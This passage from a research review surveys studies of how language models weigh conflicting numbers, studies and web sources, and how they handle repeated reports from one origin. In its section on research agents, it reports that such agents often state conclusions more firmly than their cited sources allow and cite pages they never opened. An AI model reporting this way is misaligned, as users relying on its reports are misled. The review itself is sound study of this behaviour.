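An experimenter can give a language model the same documents in two separate conversations, asking for a single number in one and a free answer in the other, so that neither answer affects the other. Free answers are closer to what users see. If a model writes in its free answer that the larger trial is more trustworthy, but gives 15 when asked for one number, the compromise appears only when it has to produce a figure. If it gives 10 or 12 as a number but writes that the evidence is mixed, its estimate is better than its wording suggests.

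## Do models average when numbers conflict?

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment by Pradhan and Goley, in which a model joins a workplace chat where four sources disagree about a number. In one scenario, an investment firm wants to know what share of a company's customers stay. A senior partner, a bank, one of the company's customers and the firm's analyst each give a figure, and the partner then asks the model for its best estimate. The other two scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

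The most informative trials are those in which the analyst disagrees with everyone else, for instance by reporting 75% when the others say 45%, 45% and 48%. The analyst's message came in six versions:

- a bare claim
- a sound method, here an analysis of 2,400 customer accounts
- the same method with plausible statistics, here a 95% interval of 72–78%
- the same method with impossible statistics, here an interval of 74.97–75.03%, which would take a sample of millions
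- technical jargon that doesn't suit the task
- the same jargon with statistics attached

### How much a lone dissenter counts

The table shows each model's average source weight for the lone analyst. A weight of 0 corresponds to the mean of the other three figures, and 1 to the analyst's own figure. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the models named the source they would rely on most instead of giving a number.

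| Model | Weight with valid statistics | Weight with impossible statistics | Named the analyst as most credible (valid statistics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 98% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 78% |

A plain average of all four figures would give the analyst a weight of 0.25. Qwen's weight was 0.24, but Qwen doesn't simply average every time, because it gave a bare claim a weight close to 0. The other models also gave a bare claim less than an equal share, at most about 0.2. Unsuitable jargon raised the analyst's weight very little. Disclosing the sources' conflicts of interest changed the average weight by only 0.02, and the partner's seniority made no difference.

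It is hard to tell whether these weights are too close to the middle, because the scenarios have no true answer. The analyst has the better evidence, having examined 2,400 accounts, while the partner offers only an impression and the other two give no method. But three sources that formed their views separately would be unlikely to agree so closely by chance. With a gap of almost 30 points, at least one side is probably badly wrong, so the truth is more likely to be near 75% or near 46% than halfway. In this example, a weight of 0.4 means an answer of about 58%, which would be hard to defend as a best guess if a model actually gave it.

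### Averaging on each trial, or a mixture of choices?

Pradhan and Goley report only mean weights, so their results offer some clues about whether the models averaged on each trial or switched between choices, but can't settle the question.

Pradhan and Goley's appendix reproduces six trials in which a model questioned the impossible statistics and then relied on the analyst anyway. In three of them, the model gave exactly the analyst's figure. In the others, the weights on the analyst's figure were 0.91, 0.80 and 0.74. The last is a real compromise. The analyst put the prevalence of a disease at 10.5%, the others put it at 3% or less, and Opus 4.5 answered 8.5%. Both kinds of answer occur, but six trials that Pradhan and Goley picked to illustrate misplaced trust are weak evidence of how common each kind is.

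If models adopted the figure of whichever source they found most credible, their weights would be close to the percentages in the table's last column. Haiku named the analyst 93% of the time but gave the analyst's figure a weight of only 0.40, so its estimates were closer to the other three sources' figures than this rule would predict. Haiku may have been averaging, or it may sometimes have sided with the majority even though it considered the analyst the best single source.

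The means also combine scenarios in which a model may have behaved differently. Pradhan and Goley estimated how much each source's figure moved the answer, across all patterns of agreement. With valid statistics, the analyst accounted for 92% of the four sources' total influence on OLMo's advertising estimates, which is close to choosing one source, but only 65% on its customer retention estimates. Each condition produced 20 answers, so plotting them individually would probably show whether the models averaged or chose.

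### Credit for impossible statistics

When the analyst's method was sound, adding impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones. A careful reader might suspect a typing error and still trust the analysis of 2,400 accounts, but that would only justify giving the analyst as much weight as the method alone would earn.

The models could often spot the flaw when they saw the claim on its own. When asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible retention interval at least 95% of the time, and Opus calculated that it was about 50 times too narrow. In the disease scenario, five models usually caught an implausibly high correlation, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model caught the impossible p-value in the advertising scenario more than 23% of the time, so the models may have trusted those statistics because they didn't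 see the problem. Every model also criticised every valid claim.

In the chat, models rarely raised the problem. Among the five models whose reasoning was visible, 12% to 29% of the retention trials included any doubt about the impossible interval, compared with fewer than 7% of trials in the other scenarios. Doubt often had little effect on the answer. In the trial mentioned earlier, where the analyst estimated 49% and the consensus was about 82%, Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" but still gave the analysis significant weight. Its answer of 52–55% corresponds to a source weight between 0.82 and 0.91.

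### Telling models to check the statistics

Pradhan and Goley tried adding three instructions. The first, to evaluate all sources critically, did not noticeably reduce the weight any model gave the analyst when the statistics were impossible. The second, to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, lowered the analyst's weight in all six models, but usually by similar amounts for valid and impossible statistics. The third was a checklist of the exact tests that would expose the flaws. A real user would seldom know to write such a checklist. The table shows the weights before and after adding it.

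| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.64 → 0.19 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.36 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. This seems too pessimistic about the checklist, which widened the gap between the two weights in every model. GPT-5.4 almost halved the weight it gave impossible statistics and hardly changed the weight it gave valid ones. However, the checklist is not a dependable remedy, because it made OLMo and Qwen give impossible statistics more weight than before.

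### What post-training changed

Pradhan and Goley tested four successive versions of OLMo 3 from post-training, the stage at which developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant: one trained on example answers, one trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, and two trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The difference in weight between a sound method and unsuitable jargon fell from 0.44 to 0.39, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61. The difference between valid and impossible statistics stayed very small, at 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06.

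Post-training therefore made OLMo better at recognising an appropriate method but barely better at discounting impossible numbers. The results cover only one family of models, and the earliest version had already been through some post-training, so they can't show at what stage of training the weakness began. They also don't show whether post-training makes a model more inclined to average.

### Human and machine advisers

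Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 combine two predictions of the same quantity over many rounds, after showing it how each predictor had done in the previous round. GPT-4 sensibly gave less weight to a predictor that had just made a large error. It also gave less weight to a predictor described as human, but only by about 1.5 points out of 100. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found the opposite preference: models followed human experts more than they followed other language models. However, it studied choices between labels rather than numerical estimates.

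The GPT-4 results also contain indirect evidence of averaging. The two weights in each round add up to 100, so their mean is always 50. If GPT-4 had adopted one prediction in every round, each weight would have been 0 or 100, which is 50 points from the mean. The published regression results imply a typical distance of only about 22 points when both predictions had large errors and 18 when both had small ones. GPT-4 therefore adopted one prediction outright in at most a fifth of the rounds with large errors and an eighth of those with small errors. In the remaining rounds it presumably answered between the two predictions, though answers outside the range would look the same.

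### Combining forecasts

Researchers can check whether a model combines real forecasts better than a simple mean does by comparing both with what happened. They usually use the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), averaged over questions.

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 questions, then told them the median forecast of a human crowd and invited them to revise. Both models' scores improved (lower is better), GPT-4's from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did better still, at 0.13 and 0.14. The models tended to move further when the human median was further from their first forecast (a correlation of almost 0.9).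 This suggests partial adjustment, but a model that usually adopted the crowd's figure and sometimes ignored it could produce a similar correlation. We can't tell from the scores whether the models moved too little or too far.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, compared several ways of combining ten forecasts from separate runs of that system.

| How the ten forecasts become one | Brier score |
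|---|---|
| A model picks the best one | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Simple mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| A model searches for facts to settle the disagreements, and replaces the mean only if it is highly confident | 0.1125 |

The exact mean of the forecasts would have scored 0.1140. The model that wrote its own forecast scored slightly worse, so it wasn't computing the exact mean, and picking one forecast scored worse still. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as the results for GPT-4 and Claude 2. The simple mean was too cautious, and extremizing it improved the score to 0.1076, a larger gain than the searching model achieved.

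The weights that models assign may add little to a plain average. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give several estimates of a probability, each with a weight. Using those weights instead of equal ones reduced the average error by less than 0.07 percentage points. These were the models' own estimates, though, and a model may have better grounds for weighting outside sources.

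A model can also overcorrect when advice contradicts its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that opposing advice changed a model's confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. At that rate, confidence that should fall by 10 points would fall by about 26. Supporting advice changed confidence by roughly the right amount.

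### Two readings of the same quantity

Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine models a quantity in text, in an image or in both, such as the position of a marker on a line. They compared each model's accuracy with that of an equal-weight mean and a precision-weighted mean of its text-only and image-only answers. Llama-4 Maverick was more accurate with both text and image than with either alone on all three tasks of this kind, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o benefited from having both on two. GPT-5 Mini read the text almost perfectly and could have relied on it alone, but it combined the text and image inefficiently.

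Ma and colleagues also found that some estimates were biased towards the centre of the range the model had recently been shown. A model can therefore give a middle answer without averaging its sources.

### A document against the model's memory

Models seem to choose one answer more often when a document contradicts what they learned in training. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models 1,294 questions, most of them with numerical answers such as drug doses and sports records. They altered the answer in an accompanying document, multiplying many figures by factors from 0.1 to 10. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time, its own 33% of the time and something else 6.5% of the time. For the other models, 10% to 26% of answers matched neither. Any average would fall in that group, along with every other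 kind of mistake, so the models averaged in a minority of these cases at most.

Models accepted a document's figure less often the further it was from their own, which is sensible because an extreme figure is more likely to be an error. They also accepted it less often when they were more confident in their own answer.

More recent work suggests that models still give their own knowledge too little weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference between two answers remains when a tool or user proposes one of them. Under Bayes' rule, a model would keep all of its initial log-odds, but nine models kept only 20% to 65% of them in arithmetic problems. If a model keeps 40%, an initial preference of 100 to 1 for the right answer shrinks to about 6 to 1, before counting the effect of the proposal itself. This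 brings the two answers closer to even odds, but the model usually gives one of them rather than a number in between.

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a written summary that contradicted a series of measurements and made them choose between "high" and "low", which ruled out averaging. The models followed the more recent source more consistently than the more reliable one, and were generally more accurate when the correct source came last in the prompt.

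### Which models average

The evidence for averaging is strongest for GPT-4, an old model, which must have given in-between answers in most rounds with two predictors. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 have each given some in-between answers, but how often they do so is unknown. For Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 and OLMo 3.1, the mean weights could come from averaging or from choosing one number in some cases and the other in the rest.

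Even if a model averages conflicting numbers, it may not be averaging too much. Pradhan and Goley's scenarios have no correct weight to compare the model's with. In the forecasting tests, where outcomes were known, models that combined forecasts by their own judgment would have done better by taking a simple mean.

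## Do models hedge when studies or articles disagree?

People who consult several studies usually want a conclusion in words, such as whether a drug works. In medicine, the standard way to reach one is a systematic review, in which a team gathers all the studies on a question, judges their quality and, where it makes sense, pools their results. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) treated 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews as the correct answers and tested whether 25 language models could reach them from the studies behind each one. The models received full articles where licences allowed and abstracts otherwise.

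Every question asked whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" was correct if the reviewers had analysed the results but couldn't draw a conclusion, and "insufficient data" was correct if the studies lacked the data for an analysis.

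### Errors on medical studies

The most accurate model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60%. Three clinicians each answered 20 of the questions, spending about ten minutes on each, and averaged 72%. They answered so few questions that their lead could be due to chance. All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

When models were wrong, they tended to be too definite. They did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower", slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. They seldom answered "uncertain effect" and usually gave a more definite answer instead. The better models often confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference".

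"No difference" is a firm finding that neither treatment is better, so a model that gives this answer when the reviewers were uncertain overstates the evidence. The error is easy to mistake for hedging because "no difference" lies midway between "higher" and "lower".

There were also errors in the other direction. The table lists some that Polzak and colleagues describe.

| Question | What the studies found | Reviewers | Model |
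|---|---|---|---|
| Do more patients survive if bystanders give chest compressions without pausing for breaths? | Three trials, none with a significant difference | Higher | No difference |
| Does donepezil improve doctors' impressions of cognition in multiple sclerosis? | A significant benefit in one trial, a non-significant one in a larger trial | Higher | Uncertain effect |
| Does closing a hole in the heart prevent more strokes than drugs do? | Three trials, none with a significant difference in its main analysis | No difference | Uncertain effect |
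| Does starting HIV drugs early raise the risk of a dangerous immune reaction? | No significant difference in one study, a higher risk in the other | Uncertain effect | Higher |
| Does doxepin reduce fatigue in Parkinson's disease? | A reduction in one trial, with 12 patients | Insufficient data | Lower |

In the chest-compression question, the model treated three non-significant results as three findings of no effect. The reviewers pooled the trials and found that patients were 1.21 times as likely to survive with continuous compressions, with a 95% interval from 1.01 to 1.46. A pooled result can be significant even when no single trial's result is. Suppose three trials each find a benefit of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3. Each trial's 95% interval runs from about −2 to 10, which includes zero. The pooled mean is still 4, but its standard error is 3/√3, or about 1.7, so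 its interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4 and excludes zero.

The donepezil trials hardly conflict. Both favoured the drug, and they differed mainly in whether the result passed the usual threshold for significance. If the drug did nothing, the probability of results at least this strong would be 0.036 in one trial and 0.097 in the other. Combining the two gives roughly 0.01, which is stronger evidence than either trial alone. DeepSeek R1 called the results conflicting and the effect uncertain. In both of these cases, the model would have done better by averaging.

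Accuracy fell when the individual studies didn't support the review's conclusion. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study, read alone, supported the correct answer, and on 41% when none did. The 92% is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study supported. Two clinicians who repeated that task on a sample agreed with the model 74% of the time.

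Models also struggled when there were no conflicting studies, and none reached 60% accuracy on questions with just one relevant study. In the doxepin error, for example, the model accepted a result that the reviewers dismissed because the trial was so small. Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to note each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. It did not consistently help, and it reduced DeepSeek V3's accuracy by almost 20%.

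### Hedging on settled questions

Cattan and colleagues, who classified why search results disagree, also tested whether models respond appropriately to each kind of disagreement. By their standard, a model should give a neutral summary where opinions or findings clash, the current or correct answer where some sources are outdated or wrong, and a direct answer where there is no conflict. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human judgments in 89 of 100 checked cases. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, met this standard.

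| Relation between the sources | Ordinary prompt | Model first names the type of conflict | Model is told the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions or findings clash | 36% | 73% | 88% |
| Some sources are outdated or wrong | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Sources answer different versions of the question | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |

Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the failures. The model typically presented a single view, or leaned strongly towards one, when opinions or findings conflicted. It often expressed uncertainty or listed several answers when the question had a settled answer. In one example, a response gave two counts of visitors to the International Space Station, 258 and "over 260", as if the sources disagreed, although another source gave a more recent count of 279.

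This kind of hedging often accompanies the right answer. Among questions with a single correct answer, 91% of the model's responses contained it, but only about 77% presented it appropriately. So at least 14% included the right answer but made it unclear, for instance by adding an outdated figure.

The low score on clashing opinions and findings is harder to interpret because Cattan and colleagues counted only a neutral summary as correct, even on factual questions such as the one about paracetamol. Some of the 64% of responses that failed may have been right to favour one side.

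Still, Gemini 2.5 Flash could write balanced summaries when it identified that one was needed. Its score doubled when the prompt made it name the type of conflict first, even though it named the right type only 65% of the time. Its score dropped slightly on questions without any conflict. The same step raised the other models' overall scores by 3 to 13 points.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) also tested how fully models report a disagreement. The researchers collected 1,814 questions with almost ten web passages each, and found explicit contradictions in 57% of them. They asked models to group the passages by answer, cover all the answers, and explain the reasons behind each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the models that fell well short. A model could do well on these tasks without judging which side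 is right.

### Asking for balance

Asking for balance is an obvious remedy for one-sided answers. Liu and colleagues gave three models web pages that disagreed about 100 contentious questions and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject of each question. They used three versions of the prompt. The first didn't mention disagreement. In the second, they briefly advised the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge conflicts. In the third and most detailed, they told it to avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed, to attribute information to its source and to point out each conflict. The table shows the share of the reports' claims that some pages supported and others contradicted.

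| Model | No advice | Brief advice | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

Advice hardly changed these shares, and detailed rules made Qwen3's slightly worse. But the measure may miss real improvements. If a report states that one page recommends a design and another advises against it, the method can split the sentence into two claims, each contradicted by some page. Detailed rules about attribution encourage such sentences, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

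The task also gave models little reason to discuss the dispute. One original question was whether infinite scrolling is a good web design technique, but a model asked for a report on infinite scrolling could reasonably describe what it is and where designers use it.

A second score suggests that the reports mostly followed the majority. On average, 15% of the relevant pages contradicted each of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims. About half the claims had no page against them, so the disputed ones were contradicted by somewhat more than a quarter of the pages on average. That is not close to an even split, so many of these claims may have needed a qualification but not a neutral summary.

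Telling models where their documents conflicted improved accuracy more than instructing them to attend to the evidence. Liu and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, pointed out the conflicts, and asked them to answer again. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points across four models, but the feedback sometimes made answers worse. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several documents stated that chewing it was illegal.

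### Research agents that overstate their sources

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, reading pages and writing a report. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines whether such reports engage in "smoothing", which means stating conclusions more firmly than the cited sources allow.

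For each main conclusion in a report, one language model searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. A judge model then compared the conclusion with all the evidence and rated it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). In one example, a report concluded that one way of generating images looked more promising than another. A cited paper found that people preferred the first method's images, but the paper's results also showed that this method scored lower on a standard test.

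The table gives results for the largest of their four sets of questions, with more than 400 conclusions per system.

| System | No smoothing (1) | Material smoothing (3 or more) | Severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 37% | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19% | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 18% | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14% | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 12% | 61% | 7% |
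| Gemini Deep Research | 2% | 93% | 35% |

Even the best systems materially overstated more than a quarter of their conclusions. Gemini Deep Research did so almost every time, and it also cited far more documents than the two GPT systems. Searching more documents gives more chances to find an exception, which might inflate Gemini's score. Within each system, however, reports that cited more documents scored about the same as those that cited fewer. Systems may overstate partly because they don't read their sources, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

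These results are strong evidence against the idea that research agents habitually hedge, but they don't measure how often agents hedge too much. Singha Roy and colleagues designed the score to catch overly strong conclusions, so a report that qualified everything, including well-established facts, would probably score well.

### Conflicts that never reach the report

In some systems, a lead agent splits a task among worker agents, which read documents separately and send back summaries. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contradictions survive this process. The researchers took 11 tasks in which an agent reviews a company's documents and reports anything worrying, and created 73 conflicts by changing figures so that documents disagreed, for instance about a year's revenue. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice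 under three arrangements, with similar budgets.

| Share of planted conflicts in which | One agent works alone | Lead may use workers | Lead must use workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50% | 63% | 69% |
| Both figures reached the lead agent | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| Both figures appeared in the report | 18% | 26% | 16% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16% | 24% | 13% |

Agents that had to use workers found the most conflicts but reported the fewest. Most of the loss happened when workers summarised what they had read. A worker that reads only one of two conflicting revenue figures can't detect the conflict and may leave the figure out. When the same worker read both figures, the reports flagged 34% of the conflicts, compared with 23% for a single agent on the same conflicts. When different workers read them, the reports flagged 10%, compared with 19% for a single agent.

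The overall difference between 16% and 13% is only 13 of 438 cases, so it is weak evidence that compulsory delegation is worse. Delegation makes agents more likely to omit the conflict, but even a single agent with both figures in its own context flagged it only about a third of the time. The success of optional delegation does not show that workers help in general, because the two GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers almost never reported both figures of a pair.

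Omitting a conflict is worse for the reader than hedging, because a report that gives one revenue figure without comment looks as reliable as one based on documents that agree.

### Users who doubt the science

Hedging might also be a way of pleasing the user. For example, a model might present both sides when someone who doubts climate change asks about it. Cheon tested this with three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution. The question stayed the same, but the user sounded neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

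None of the models resorted to false balance in a single exchange. On climate change, Llama asserted the scientific consensus more often to sceptical users. Qwen also asserted it somewhat more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral's answers hardly changed. Expressing concern instead of doubt had almost no effect on any model's answers, so Llama and Qwen were probably responding to the scepticism itself.

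Cheon then looked for traces of the user's attitude in the numbers each model computes while processing text. From these numbers, a simple classifier could tell strongly sceptical prompts from neutral ones perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral may therefore have stayed firm because it barely detected the doubt. If so, more obvious doubt could make it less firm, but it became more assertive when Cheon made the user increasingly sceptical over five turns.

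The longer conversations did weaken some answers. Llama stated climate facts less firmly but corrected climate myths more firmly, so the average of the two barely changed. Qwen's answers became less assertive overall. Llama also rebutted vaccine myths less firmly when the user was strongly sceptical, even in a single exchange.

This is good evidence that these models don't generally retreat to false balance, but the pressure came from a user's opinion, and the models had no conflicting documents to weigh. They had also presumably learned the scientific consensus from a great deal of training text. A model that resists a user who doubts climate change might still hedge about two unfamiliar drug trials that disagree.

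### Taking a side when arguments conflict

In some of the earliest work on conflicting web pages, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied what makes one page more convincing to a model than another. They assembled a collection of contentious yes/no questions with web pages on each side, which Cattan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues later reused. Wan and colleagues compared pages in pairs and found that a page's relevance to the question mattered most. A relevant page isn't necessarily reliable, so a model that chooses this way could easily side with the weaker evidence.

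Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, objected that the wording of such questions can push a model towards one answer. They rewrote 107 American controversies in neutral terms and showed models no arguments, arguments for only one side, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. The model then had to pick one of two positions. They asked each question in six wordings, 15 times each. They tested five models on all the issues and four more on the ten issues on which the first five disagreed most.

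Models generally chose a side more often when it had more arguments. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93% of the time. With one for and three against, it opposed removal only 59% of the time, but this rose to 97% when all the arguments were against removal.

Other shifts were more abrupt than they would have been if the models had given each argument equal weight. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, an American health insurance law, unfavourably when it saw only arguments against the law. With one argument in favour and three against, only 7% of its answers were unfavourable. For eight of the nine models, there was at least one issue on which a single contrary argument changed more than half of the answers.

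The models had to choose a position, so these percentages show how often they chose each side, not how balanced any one answer was. Most of the issues also depend partly on values, so there is usually no correct percentage to compare them with.

When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83% of the time and on reparations for slavery 74% of the time. These refusals disappeared when it was given arguments, even evenly balanced ones, perhaps because the task then looked more like judging a debate than stating its own political views.

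Models tended to take a side when forecasting, though they were free to give a neutral answer. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that models given two invented news articles pointing in opposite directions made a confident forecast in one direction, even though the conflict appeared in their written reasoning. In one example from the paper, reversing the order of the articles reversed the forecast.

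### When each response appears

The same model can hedge on one question and take a side on another, so whether it hedges depends at least as much on the kind of question as on the model. The table groups the results by what the models did.

| Response | Conditions in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| Hedging | Some sources were merely out of date, or there was no real conflict; medical studies agreed in direction but differed in statistical significance; a model had to state a position on a political controversy without seeing any arguments |
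| Choosing | The format allowed only two positions; a forecast had opposing articles behind it; opinions or findings clashed and the prompt said nothing about conflict; a weak medical study reported a clear effect |
| Reporting both | The prompt named the type of conflict or made the model name it; less reliably, one agent read both of the conflicting figures |
| Omitting the conflict | An agent condensed many sources into a long report; different agents read the conflicting figures; the user asked about a general subject and not about the disputed point |

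In these studies, models chose a side or left information out more often than they hedged, but some of the studies could hardly have detected hedging. The smoothing score measures excessive confidence, and the test with 107 controversies did not allow a neutral position. The medical questions and the search questions allowed errors in both directions, and models made both kinds. On the medical questions, models more often said too much than too little. On the search questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to hedge when the answer was settled and to take sides when it was disputed, so making it more cautious on every question would reduce its side-taking but make it hedge even more on settled answers.

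## Do models notice that several reports share one origin?

When models take a side in a conflict, they may just be following the claim that appears most often. If several reports share one origin, counting them separately can then move a model away from a middle answer that the evidence supports. In the earlier example of three outlets repeating one agency's report, double counting turned a correct probability of 0.5 into 0.94. To avoid this error, a model has to recognise the shared origin, work out how much the repeated reports still add, and use both in its answer, but most experiments test only part of this process.

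### A test with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues tested the calculation on its own by telling models exactly how the reports arose. The reports are the same artificial ones as in the earlier comparison of simple rules, and every case works in the same way:

1. A hidden state is either 1 or 0. The prior probability of 1 is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
2. Two sources each take a reading of the state. Each reading is right with probability a, independently of the other.
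3. Each source issues three reports of its reading. With probability e, a report states the opposite of the reading.
4. The model sees the six reports, the source of each one and all the probabilities, and estimates how likely the state is to be 1.

A report is right if the reading is right and the report matches it, or if the reading is wrong and an error in the report cancels that out. If a is the probability that the reading is right and e is the probability that the report misstates it, the report's reliability is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Shao and colleagues kept this at 0.65 and varied the correlation between errors in one source's reports. At a correlation of 0, the readings are always right and each report independently misstates them 35% of the time. At a correlation of 1, the reports always match the reading, which is right 65% of the time.

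If all three of a source's reports say 1, their likelihood ratio is

[a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³] ÷ [ae³ + (1 − a)(1 − e)³]

At a correlation of 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, which gives a ratio of 2.87. A single report has a ratio of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86. Dividing the logarithm of 2.87 by the logarithm of 1.86 gives 1.70, so the three agreeing reports count as 1.70 independent ones. The second report adds the equivalent of 0.53 independent reports, and the third adds only 0.18. If a source's reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side, whatever the correlation.

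In one of the paper's examples, the prior is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.3. One source reports 1 three times, and the other reports 1 twice and 0 once. The odds of 1 are 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.3, or a probability of 84%. Treating all six reports as independent would give 92%.

### How much weight the models gave

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such cases to each of four models. The table shows the average weight the models gave to three agreeing reports, where a weight of 1 equals one independent report.

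| Correlation | Correct weight | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Opus and Sol missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 in only three cases between them. When Shao and colleagues replaced a report with a labelled copy or rewording of an earlier one, both models correctly treated the replacement as adding no evidence.

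Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight even when they were independent, so part of its error is a general overreaction to evidence. But it also counted the second and third reports almost in full at a correlation of 1, where they only repeat the first. Starting from even odds, three such reports justify a probability of 65%, but Haiku's weight of 2.9 corresponds to about 86%. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, made the same mistake, with weights of 3.4 and 5.5.

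Luna tended to neglect the reports rather than average them. More than half of its answers equalled the prior, which is right only when the two sources cancel out. Repeating a prior of 0.5 looks like splitting the difference, but only a third of the cases had that prior, so Luna must also have repeated priors of 0.25 and 0.75.

The gap between the models may be partly due to their settings. Opus and Sol reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with their reasoning modes off. Haiku could still write out its working as part of the answer. In a later run on 998 of the cases, Shao and colleagues told it not to, and the number of exact answers fell from 375 to 75.

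### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source and treat it as 65% reliable. The table shows how many percentage points each model's answers typically were from the correct probability, with and without this instruction.

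| Correlation | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 1 → 21 | 12 → 21 | 28 → 25 |
| 0.3 | at most 1 → 15 | 14 → 16 | 22 → 21 |
| 0.6 | at most 1 → 11 | 15 → 11 | 21 → 19 |
| 1 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 3 | 17 → 16 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the instruction in every case. They had been weighing the six reports correctly, and the instruction made them discard four. As in the earlier comparison of rules, keeping only a source's first report loses information unless its reports are identical, so the instruction did no harm at a correlation of 1. At that correlation, it helped Haiku a great deal by replacing a calculation Haiku got wrong with a simple one it usually got right.

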